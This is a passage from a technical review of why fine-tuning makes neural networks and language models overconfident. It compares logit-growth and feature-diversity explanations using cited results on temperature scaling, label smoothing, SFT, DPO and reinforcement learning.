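Guo and colleagues also found that deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, which they attribute to large networks being able to reach a lower training loss. Stronger weight decay improved calibration, even well past the point of best accuracy. This is some evidence against the diversity explanation, because Galanti and colleagues found that weight decay also pushes networks towards low-rank weights. If low rank were the main source of overconfidence, more weight decay should have made overconfidence worse. The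 evidence is indirect, though, since Guo and colleagues did not measure rank and say that they cannot claim causality.

Early studies reached different conclusions about how miscalibrated fine-tuned language models are. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) found that BERT and RoBERTa were calibrated on in-distribution data after fine-tuning, and much better calibrated on out-of-distribution data than models without pretraining. *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reported that fine-tuned language models can be even more miscalibrated than other networks, and attributed this to their very large number of parameters.

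The disagreement may come partly from stopping training at different points. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, tracked calibration throughout fine-tuning while varying six factors. Confidence kept increasing whether or not the predictions were right, and they concluded that the models do not learn to become calibrated. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, also describe confidence increasing during training regardless of accuracy. A model can therefore look well calibrated after a short run and overconfident after a longer one.

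### The size of the head after linear probing

LP-FT offers a way to tell the two explanations apart, because it preserves features but enlarges the head. Tomihari and Sato explain the enlargement by writing each logit as a product of three factors:

zₖ = ‖vₖ‖ · ‖φ(x)‖ · cos τₖ

Here vₖ is the head's weight vector for class k, φ(x) is the feature vector and τₖ is the angle between them. When cos τₖ is positive for the correct class and negative for the others, lengthening any vₖ lowers the loss, so gradient descent lengthens them all.

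This pressure fades as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Full fine-tuning can reach such probabilities by adapting the features. Linear probing usually cannot separate the classes perfectly, so the pressure persists, and only the head is trained. The head's weights therefore grow much more than in full fine-tuning.

The neural tangent kernel argument then shows what a large head does in the second stage. For a small step from the starting point, the logits of an input x change by

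η Σᵢ [P(x, xᵢ) + F(x, xᵢ)] δᵢ

where η is the learning rate and δᵢ is the prediction error on training example i. P is the contribution of changes in the head, and depends only on the pretrained features. F is the contribution of changes in the features, and grows with the square of the head's norm. On RTE, the relative size of F's contribution was 0.21 for full fine-tuning and 0.99 for LP-FT. The large head that reduces distortion can therefore also make the logits too large.

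The table compares LP-FT with full fine-tuning (FT) of RoBERTa on six text classification tasks. If calibration depended mainly on preserving features, LP-FT should have the lower ECE. "Movement" is the distance between the feature vectors before and after fine-tuning, and the last two columns show the ECE after temperature scaling.

| Task | Movement, FT | Movement, LP-FT | ECE, FT | ECE, LP-FT | Scaled ECE, FT | Scaled ECE, LP-FT |
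|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 21.2 | 3.3 | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.051 | 0.055 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 22.3 | 2.3 | 0.136 | 0.189 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| WiC (word meanings) | 20.8 | 2.3 | 0.259 | 0.295 | 0.089 | 0.077 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 19.1 | 3.1 | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 21.1 | 1.8 | 0.107 | 0.104 | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 23.1 | 7.0 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.020 |

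LP-FT moved the features only about a tenth to a third as far, yet had higher ECE on five of the six tasks. Keeping features close to their pretrained values did not improve calibration here. However, these tests are in-distribution, and the distance features move does not measure their diversity.

Temperature scaling removed between 39% and 87% of the error. Temperature scaling is equivalent to shrinking the head, because dividing the logits by the temperature T is the same as dividing the head's weights and biases by T. On two other tasks, CB and WSC, it helped little or increased the error, probably because the validation sets used to choose the temperature had only 25 and 56 examples.

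The size of the head cannot fully explain overconfidence. On RTE, the head stayed small under full fine-tuning and grew large under LP-FT, yet the two models had almost the same ECE. One reason is that RoBERTa's pretrained feature vectors are nearly parallel, so LP-FT needs large head weights just to separate them. Full fine-tuning can instead widen the margins by lengthening the feature vectors or turning them towards the head's weight vectors.

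Scaling all the feature vectors by the same factor leaves their effective rank unchanged, but aligning the vectors within each class, as in neural collapse, lowers it. Logit growth and diversity loss can therefore occur together in full fine-tuning, and one may be causing the other.

### What a single temperature can repair

Temperature scaling can help separate the two explanations. In the one-feature example, a temperature of 3 restores perfect calibration. But no temperature can restore a lost feature, because inputs with the same features get the same logits, and dividing those logits by the same T leaves them equal to each other. An error that disappears after scaling is therefore more likely to come from logits that are too large overall.

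Temperature scaling removes much of the calibration error in image classifiers tested on in-distribution data. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet networks on photographs of 200 bird species and 196 kinds of car. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 0.092 to 0.019 for birds and from 0.043 to 0.024 for cars. They also tested vector scaling, which multiplies each class's logit by its own number. The fitted numbers were nearly equal, so vector scaling had nearly the same effect as a single temperature.

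*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends applying temperature scaling before comparing models' calibration, to remove average over- or underconfidence. This typically makes up much of a model's miscalibration, for example when the model is trained too long or too briefly, and it can hide other differences between models.

However, in-distribution (ID) tests provide little information about lost features. The model that could no longer distinguish clear inputs from ambiguous ones was perfectly calibrated on data like its fine-tuning data. The diagnosis requires fitting a temperature on ID data and testing on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Oh and colleagues did this for CLIP ViT-B/16, choosing the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on ImageNet and applying it to every test set. The accuracies in the table are the fine-tuned model's.

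| Test data | Accuracy | ECE, zero-shot | ECE, fine-tuned | ECE, fine-tuned and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 81.5% | 0.0570 | 0.0884 | 0.0463 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 71.7% | 0.0548 | 0.1468 | 0.0786 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 70.1% | 0.0541 | 0.1164 | 0.0484 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 44.0% | 0.0967 | 0.3000 | 0.1798 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49.1% | 0.0850 | 0.2544 | 0.1408 |
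| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 52.6% | 0.0780 | 0.2753 | 0.1820 |
| Average of the five OOD datasets | 57.5% | 0.0736 | 0.2186 | 0.1259 |

A single temperature fitted without any OOD data reduced the OOD calibration error by 42%, from 0.219 to 0.126. This suggests that fine-tuning inflated the logits on all kinds of images, and that this inflation accounts for 0.093 of the error. The remaining error is well above the zero-shot model's, so damaged features may also contribute.

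Some of the calibration error that temperature scaling removes may come from a change that also reduced feature diversity. Neural collapse, for example, lowers the effective rank and widens the margins at the same time, and temperature scaling would undo the effect of the wider margins on confidence. Comparing the removed error with the remaining error therefore doesn't separate the effect of logit growth from that of lost diversity.

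The error that remains after temperature scaling can also arise with intact features. Suppose the true logit is z₁ + z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent features, but the fine-tuned head computes 3z₁ + z₂. Inputs that differ only in z₁ need a temperature of 3, and inputs that differ only in z₂ need a temperature of 1. Any single temperature therefore leaves some error, even though the features have lost no diversity. Oh and colleagues make the general point that temperature scaling treats all predictions as overconfident to a similar extent, which limits its benefit under distribution shift.

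Accuracy gains on ImageNet also contribute to the remainder. From ImageNet to the OOD average, the zero-shot model's accuracy falls by 10 points, from 68% to 58%, while the fine-tuned model's falls by 24 points, from about 82%. A temperature fitted on ImageNet matches confidence to ImageNet accuracy, so the fine-tuned model's confidence has to fall much further than the zero-shot model's to stay calibrated on OOD data. If the fine-tuned model was overconfident in every bin after scaling, its average OOD confidence was about 0.70, which means its confidence fell only about half as much as needed. The shortfall could be due to lost features, or to pretrained features that never carried enough information about which images would be hard.

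A fair baseline would be the zero-shot model with its own fitted temperature. For every dataset, Oh and colleagues report the same values for this baseline as for contrastive fine-tuning, which is probably a copying error.

The results for other methods show how much the outcome depends on the starting point:

| Method | OOD ECE | OOD ECE with a temperature fitted on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.2186 | 0.1259 |
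| LP-FT | 0.1468 | 0.0979 |
| Contrastive fine-tuning | 0.1836 | 0.1217 |
| CaRot | 0.0791 | 0.0931 |

Temperature scaling made CaRot's calibration worse on OOD data, although it improved its ImageNet ECE from 0.0470 to 0.0401. CaRot was probably underconfident on ImageNet because of its soft targets, so the fitted temperature raised its confidence everywhere. Scaling reduced the calibration gap between full fine-tuning and CaRot from 0.140 to 0.033. Rescaling the logits of an ordinary fine-tuned model could therefore have achieved much of CaRot's advantage in calibration.

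Fitting the temperature on the OOD data would give a lower error but a worse diagnosis. The model with the dropped feature gives every input a confidence of 0.75. A temperature of about 2.1 would lower this to 0.63, its accuracy on the harder data, and bring the ECE to zero. The model would still give clear and ambiguous inputs the same confidence. Detecting that kind of damage requires measuring how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

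### Fine-tuning on what the model already knows

Logits start to grow once the model gets the training answers right. A pretrained language model gets many of them right before fine-tuning, so for those examples the growth can begin at the first step. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such examples cause the overconfidence.

They sorted the questions in a dataset into known and unknown by sampling several of the model's answers to each and checking whether they were right. They then used OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, to build six fine-tuning sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each set and measured its ECE on OpenBookQA and on two OOD datasets, ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) and MathQA.

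Calibration got worse on both ID and OOD data as the share of known questions grew. Replacing one fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to raise the ECE. The training curves look much like those of Guo and colleagues. With known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing, whereas the two rose together with unknown questions. The pattern also appeared with Llama2-13B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

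Logit growth could explain the overconfidence, but it may not be the only cause. After fine-tuning on known questions, average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. Wang and colleagues measured how well confidence separated the two using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At step 600, the AUROC was 0.77 after training on known questions and 0.85 after training on unknown ones. Multiplying all logits by the same number changes this ranking little, and not at all when there are only two possible answers. Training on known questions therefore seems to leave the model with less usable information about its own errors. A loss of features would have the same effect, but the experiment did not measure the features.

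Known questions are also easier. Training on hard questions repeatedly lowers the probability of answers the model favoured, which may reduce its confidence regardless of what pretraining covered. Removing a quarter of the known questions from the full training sets improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA, so the account does not lead to a simple remedy.

Wang and colleagues therefore keep the known examples and train on them differently. Their method, CogCalib, treats an example as known when its current loss is below a threshold, which it updates during training:

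loss = cross-entropy + α · calibration penalty, with the penalty applied only to known examples

The penalty can be label smoothing or a term that discourages low entropy. The table gives the ECE of Llama3-8B after fine-tuning on OpenBookQA, with temperatures fitted on held-out OpenBookQA questions.

| Test data | Standard fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | CogCalib with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
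| OpenBookQA (ID) | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.135 | 0.104 | 0.024 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.075 |
| MMLU, business | 0.184 | 0.161 | 0.098 |
| MMLU, psychology | 0.234 | 0.213 | 0.148 |

Applying the confidence penalty to all examples, or to a random selection of the same size, lowered accuracy. This supports the idea that known and unknown examples play different roles. It is weaker evidence about what causes overconfidence, because a confidence penalty would improve an overconfident model's calibration regardless of the cause.

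Temperature scaling reduced overconfidence much less here than in the RoBERTa experiments, even on in-distribution data. This is odd because some temperature always brings an overconfident model's average confidence down to its accuracy. The procedure used to fit the temperature may be responsible, so the large overconfidence that remains is not good evidence of lost features.

Temperatures also transfer badly between answer formats. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on MedMCQA, a medical dataset they had converted to written answers. When they applied the temperature fitted there to OpenBookQA's multiple-choice questions, the ECE rose from 0.080 to 0.548. Accuracy was 65%, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.35 of the 0.548, and the rest must come from underconfidence. A temperature fitted on conversations may be just as unsuitable for an exam.

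### When cross-entropy should give calibrated confidence

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues theoretically that training with cross-entropy should produce calibrated language models, including after SFT. It defines confidence over whole answers: sample many answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and treat each group's share of the samples as the model's confidence in that answer. Calibration is then measured by comparing these shares with how often the answers are right.

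The argument is that a simple adjustment to a miscalibrated model would lower its expected loss. In the one-feature example, tripling the head weight raises the expected loss at z = 1 from 0.58 to 0.86, so training on fresh data would shrink the weight again. If a simple adjustment cannot lower a model's loss, the model must already be calibrated with respect to that adjustment. For whole answers, the theory also requires that the model can predict the distribution of its own final answers from the question. Step-by-step (chain-of-thought) reasoning can break this condition.

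Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization do not minimize cross-entropy on example answers, so the theory neither predicts nor rules out calibration after them. On this view, an assistant's overconfidence may come from these later stages of post-training, with supervised fine-tuning contributing little.

This is compatible with logit growth because the theory requires a low loss on the whole distribution of questions and answers, whereas fine-tuning lowers the loss on a limited set of examples, often in several passes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* notes that overfitting can cause poor calibration even when the loss is minimized by predicting the true probabilities. The theory also covers only questions from the training distribution, so it does not guarantee that a model fine-tuned on conversations will be calibrated on an exam.

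Held-out examples from the SFT dataset can help distinguish these explanations. If logit growth is the main cause, the model should also become overconfident on these examples, more so with each pass through the training data, and a temperature fitted on them should remove much of the calibration error on exams. If the model stays calibrated on the held-out examples but is overconfident on exams after a single pass, lost features become a more plausible cause, as does a shift that the pretrained features could not have handled either.

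## Confidence after supervised fine-tuning of language models

Supervised fine-tuning can badly damage a language model's calibration, leave it almost unchanged, or improve it. The effect depends largely on how well calibrated the model was beforehand and how closely the test data resemble the fine-tuning data.

### English exams

In controlled experiments in 2025, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on Alpaca, Tulu3Mixture and OpenHermes, all collections of instructions with example answers. They trained each model with and without label smoothing at a rate of 0.1, then tested both versions on MMLU with five solved questions in each prompt. The table gives the ECE with and without smoothing.

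| Model | Alpaca | Alpaca, smoothed | Tulu3Mixture | Tulu3Mixture, smoothed | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 | 0.094 | 0.096 | 0.028 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.113 | 0.073 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.343 | 0.125 | 0.341 | 0.020 | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing changed MMLU accuracy by at most about one percentage point. It also lowered ECE in every comparison on two other multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. One of these comparisons is doubtful, because the HellaSwag results for Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B after fine-tuning on Alpaca are identical in every digit.

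Gemma2-2B was by far the worst calibrated model. After ordinary training on OpenHermes, it got 54% of the MMLU questions right, and its average confidence was about 89% if it was overconfident in every bin. Llama3-8B got 65% right, with an average confidence of 69% on the same assumption. This would make the least accurate model the most confident. For the two larger models, ECE was two to three times as high after training on Alpaca as after training on OpenHermes.

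These figures do not show how much of the error SFT caused, because Huang and colleagues present the models' calibration before tuning only in diagrams. Some of those diagrams compare base models with publicly released instruction-tuned versions, which often have also had preference training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT.

### Small models with large vocabularies

Label smoothing helped less in smaller models. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters on the same instructions, the benefit shrank with size. They explain this with a lower limit on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. If the head has V possible tokens and the extractor D features, then for large V the limit is approximately

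entropy ≥ ln(1 + Ve^(−L)) + L · Ve^(−L) / (1 + Ve^(−L)), with L = ρ√D

Here ρ is the largest singular value of the head multiplied by the largest absolute value any feature can take, so L limits the length of the logit vector. With few features and many tokens, the logits may be too short for one token to receive nearly all the probability. When they are, the model cannot become very overconfident, so label smoothing has little to correct.

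This limit exists but probably has no effect in practice. With a vocabulary of 256,000, the entropy must be at least 11.7 when L is 10, close to the maximum of 12.5. When L is 20, the minimum is only 0.01, and the model can give one token a probability of 0.9995. Gemma2-2B has 2,304 features, so it reaches L = 20 with a ρ of only 0.42. In addition, the limit applies to the whole vocabulary, whereas a multiple-choice test compares only a few candidate answers. A model can spread its probability over thousands of tokens and still give A a much higher probability than B, C or D.

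The explanation also fits Gemma2-2B poorly, since the model is small and has a very large vocabulary, yet was the most overconfident in the table. Huang and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to soft-capping, a step in Gemma2 models that compresses large logits towards a fixed maximum. They write that it lowers the limit on entropy. But by their formula, smaller logits mean a smaller L and a higher limit, so soft-capping should make overconfidence harder. The smaller benefit in the small Llama models may be real, but its cause is unclear.

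### Languages absent from the tuning data

The 2026 multilingual study by Huang and colleagues is better evidence about SFT because it includes ECE values from before tuning. They tested Gemma2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on GlobalMMLU and on MMLU-ProX, a harder exam in 29 languages with up to ten options per question. The table gives the average ECE.

| Model and tuning data | GlobalMMLU, base | GlobalMMLU, SFT | GlobalMMLU, smoothed SFT | MMLU-ProX, base | MMLU-ProX, SFT | MMLU-ProX, smoothed SFT |
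|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, OpenHermes | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.087 |
| Gemma2-2B, Tulu3Mixture | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu3Mixture | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenHermes | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.153 |
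| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu3Mixture | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.148 |

SFT worsened the calibration of all three models on GlobalMMLU, but the effect was many times larger for Gemma2-2B than for Mistral-7B. Gemma2-2B's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2% after fine-tuning on OpenHermes. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence rose from about 38% to 69%. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by two percentage points and, under the same assumption, its average confidence rose by three. Label smoothing brought every model's ECE back to within 0.015 of its value before SFT.

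Huang and colleagues state that instruction tuning worsens calibration in all languages, but their average expected calibration error (ECE) for Mistral-7B on MMLU-ProX fell from 0.150 to 0.132 after tuning on OpenHermes and to 0.129 after tuning on Tulu3Mixture. Calibration probably improved because the model became more accurate, not because it became more cautious. Its accuracy rose by 3.7 and 7.4 points, and if it was overconfident throughout, its confidence rose by only 1.9 and 5.3 points.

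The MMLU-ProX results may contain errors. The untuned Llama model's accuracy of 19.2% and ECE of 0.143 imply an average confidence of at most 33.5%. With confidence that low, the entropy of its probabilities must average at least 1.58 bits (1.09 nats), but the reported value is 0.391. The GlobalMMLU figures don't have this contradiction.

The problem is clearest for Yoruba, which does not occur in the tuning data. After tuning on either dataset, the models became more confident on Yoruba questions, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Label smoothing reduced this overconfidence, even though it was applied only to examples in other languages.

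Training in one language does not always raise confidence in others. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning on Arabic increased the entropy of answers from models that were already well calibrated, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and hardly improved their accuracy. These models had already been instruction-tuned, so the result describes a second round of fine-tuning, not the step from a base model to an assistant.

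### Other ways to measure confidence

Unlike answers to exams with fixed options, translations and longer answers may not be simply right or wrong, so researchers need a different measure. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality. It is calculated by discarding outputs, least confident first, and tracking the average quality of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

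A model can have a perfect PRR and a poor ECE. For example, if half of a model's answers are wrong, and it gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98, its PRR is perfect but its ECE is about 0.49.

The study fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, and tested twelve confidence scores for each model and task. PRR fell in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 statistically significant) and rose in 104 (47 statistically significant). The study concludes that SFT changes the reliability of confidence scores in an unpredictable direction.

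This near-even split may be an artefact of a sign error. For BART, a small transformer, on the reading task, the PRR of average token probability rose by 0.626 and that of average token entropy fell by 0.638. Similar opposite changes appear throughout the results. High entropy means low confidence, so this would happen if the study had ranked outputs by entropy without reversing its sign. Average token probability needs no reversal, and its PRR rose in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task. Four of the five falls were in mathematics. If the entropy results do have the wrong sign, SFT usually improved the ranking of answers on the task it trained.

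Between the first pass through the data and the end of training, Llama-3.1-8B became more confident but less accurate on 51% of the reading questions, and less confident but more accurate on 12%. Confidence was also slightly higher for questions that resembled the training data. The study reports the opposite drift, towards underconfidence, for scores based on agreement between repeated outputs, but its example of such a score is a variance, so the same doubt about signs applies.

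*Continual Calibration* (2026) measures the coverage of prediction sets, which is how often a model's set of possible answers includes the right one. The sets are sized to reach a chosen coverage, such as 90%. In Pythia-1.4B, average coverage fell from 90% to 67% after one round of fine-tuning on film reviews. On MNLI, an inference task, it fell from 87% to 34%, while accuracy changed by only two points. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore make a model's probabilities on another task less reliable even when its accuracy there barely changes.

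Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study free-running text. They call a model calibrated if

average entropy of its own text = average log loss on human text

The log loss is the cross-entropy loss, measured here on human-written text. If the average entropy of the model's predictions is lower than this loss, the model is overconfident, because the loss is higher than its predicted probabilities imply. Both quantities are averages, so they can match even if the model is overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another.

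Cao and colleagues found that base models had too much entropy, and that the excess grew as they wrote longer texts. Instruction-tuned versions had lower entropy but a higher loss on human text, and in the largest models the entropy became too low. Part of the higher loss may reflect a difference in style between assistants' writing and the human texts, which were Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. The study used released assistants, so its results do not separate the effects of SFT from those of later training.

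### Preference training and reinforcement learning

The later stages of post-training have different goals from SFT, and theory suggests that they are worse for calibration. Suppose that, given everything a model can tell about a question, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3. If the model gives A a probability of q, the cross-entropy loss is lowest at q = 0.7. A reward of 1 for each right answer leads elsewhere:

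expected reward = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, so reinforcement learning favours complete certainty in A. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has a similar tendency. Its loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one than it was in the starting model. If the same answer is always preferred, the loss keeps falling however large that increase becomes.

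*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests this with three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. When confidence was measured over whole answers, the base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was clearly miscalibrated. Because all three versions come from the same pretrained model, comparing them gives better evidence than comparing unrelated models.

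Released assistants can be extremely overconfident. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the label-smoothing studies, tested five base models and their assistant versions on about 22,000 factual questions. It measured an answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The last two columns count wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

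| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | ECE, base | ECE, assistant | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% | 41.6% | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 37.9% | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 45.6% | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% | 47.6% | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 |
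| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% | 43.4% | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 |

Part of the increase in ECE comes from lower accuracy. Llama's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, which accounts for about 0.10 of its 0.24 increase in ECE if the assistant was overconfident in every bin.

The prompt format also affects confidence. The base models saw a few solved examples, whereas the assistants received the questions in their usual chat format. When the researchers gave the assistants the base models' plain prompts, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for an earlier 8-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers still attribute most of the overconfidence to changes in the weights. For Llama and Qwen, however, their figures indicate that the chat format accounts for most of the increase, although these two assistants still made four to six times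 as many confident errors as their base models when given plain prompts.

The confidence measure may explain some of the format's effect. Suppose an assistant answers a question with a ten-token sentence in which the name that answers it is one token with a probability of 0.3, and each of the other tokens has a probability of 0.99. The confidence, measured as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, is 0.88, but it would be 0.3 if the assistant gave only the name. A full sentence can therefore get a high confidence score even when the model assigns a low probability to the fact it contains.

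*The Alignment Paradox* also follows a model based on Llama-3.1-8B through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. SFT reduced the entropy of the answer's first token, and preference training then widened the gaps between logits. In a separate experiment, limiting these gaps during DPO reduced Mistral-7B's confident errors by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO. This fits the logit-growth explanation, but limiting the gaps would reduce overconfidence whatever its cause.

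### When supervised fine-tuning improves calibration

SFT can improve calibration if a model is already overconfident. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) took Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on seven tasks. They used the same data to compare SFT, DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same question. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 after SFT, 0.117 after DPO and 0.135 after GRPO.

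The test questions came from the same seven tasks as the training data. For mathematics and open questions, Xie and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct. The training data included examples of this self-assessment, so SFT directly taught the model how often it was right.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on 500 examples of either commonsense questions or content moderation, in which the model decides whether a request is safe. They included tests on different datasets. The table gives the ECE of the 4-billion-parameter model.

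| Test data | Relation to training data | Before | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Same dataset | 0.210 | 0.088 | 0.170 |
| OpenBookQA | Different questions, similar format | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Same dataset | 0.243 | 0.053 | 0.110 |
| XSTest | Different requests, same decision | 0.182 | 0.083 | 0.122 |

SFT also gave the lowest ECE on all four datasets for the models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. GRPO produced more accurate models in most cases, but their confidence remained close to 100% for most answers.

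The GRPO models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, whereas the SFT models answered at once. When a model has just written that B must be the right choice, the next token is almost certain to be B, even if the reasoning was weak. Yaldiz and colleagues found that the final token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the training objective with the effect of writing out the reasoning.

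Even so, the OOD results for SFT are hard to reconcile with a general claim that SFT harms calibration by making features less diverse. Deciding between "safe" and "unsafe" requires very few features, so the loss of diversity should be especially large for this task. Yet calibration on XSTest improved for all three models. The effect of a small loss of diversity could have gone unnoticed, since the models started out so overconfident and the training was short.

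SFT can also have almost no effect on calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary SFT left ECE on a multiple-choice test 0.001 above the base model's. Reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the user raised ECE by another 0.005, which was not statistically significant.

Earlier work disagrees about which training stage is mainly responsible for poor calibration. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), one study attributes it mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic data. Another attributes it to "preference collapse", in which optimizing for people's preferences leads a model to ignore other answers that may be correct. Both could be right for different models. All the models discussed here date from 2025 or earlier, so how much each stage contributes may differ in newer assistants.

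### What the explanations predict

Several of these results could follow either from a loss of feature diversity or from growing logits. The two explanations differ more clearly in the following predictions:

| Case | If lost diversity is the main cause | If logit growth is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Languages absent from the tuning data | Confidence moves towards the level in familiar languages | Confidence rises least where the model had little preference between answers |
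| One temperature, fitted on held-out tuning data | Much of the error on exams remains | Most of the error on exams disappears |
| Label smoothing | Features become more diverse as calibration improves | Gaps between logits shrink, whatever happens to diversity |
| Larger models | Less overconfidence, if they lose fewer features | More overconfidence, if they fit the training answers more closely |

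**Languages.** Suppose a model's top answer out of four leads each of the other three by 1.5 logits in English and 0.2 in Yoruba. Its confidence is then 0.60 in English and 0.29 in Yoruba. If fine-tuning doubles all the logits, confidence rises to 0.87 in English and 0.33 in Yoruba, a much smaller increase in Yoruba. If fine-tuning instead removes the features that mark a question as unfamiliar, confidence in Yoruba should move towards the English level.

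The Yoruba result of Huang and colleagues fits both explanations, because both allow confidence to rise without a change in accuracy. A better test would compare the rise in confidence in each of the 42 languages with the model's confidence in that language before tuning. Logit growth need not be exactly uniform, so only a large departure from the expected pattern would be evidence against that explanation.

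The main results of the two label-smoothing studies do not include a temperature fitted on held-out instructions and tested on exams. The nearest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, whose temperatures removed little of the calibration error even on the exam used to fit them. Their result is therefore weak evidence of lost features.

If fine-tuning removes useful features, a model's confidence should become worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the AUROC for this ranking rose from 0.806 to 0.879 after SFT. This is some indirect evidence against a loss of useful features on the trained tasks, but the third link of the diversity explanation concerns data outside those tasks.

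*The Alignment Paradox* reports that a score based on how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning had an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but 0.51, barely better than chance, in fully post-trained assistants. The assistants may not have lost information. A model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.99 repeats it in all ten samples about 90% of the time, so the score is usually zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Sampling at a higher temperature could make the score differ between right and wrong answers again.

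Under both explanations, label smoothing should improve calibration, and it did in every comparison by Huang and colleagues. They did not measure whether the features became more diverse, so their tests do not show why smoothing helped. To test whether feature diversity is the reason, one could freeze the feature extractor after ordinary SFT and retrain only the head with smoothing. If calibration improved just as much, more diverse features could not be the reason.

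If the prior-knowledge explanation is right, smoothing should also work best on examples the model already knows. Wang and colleagues found that applying a confidence penalty to all examples lowered accuracy. In the English experiments, smoothing every example lowered accuracy by at most about one point on any of the three tests. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues trained on the questions they tested, whereas instruction data have little to do with the exams.

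Mukhoti and colleagues found less forgetting in larger image models, so the diversity explanation suggests that fine-tuning should harm calibration less in larger language models. The logit-growth explanation suggests more harm in larger models if they reach a lower training loss, as Guo and colleagues proposed. The prior-knowledge explanation also suggests more harm, since larger models can usually produce more of the training answers before fine-tuning.

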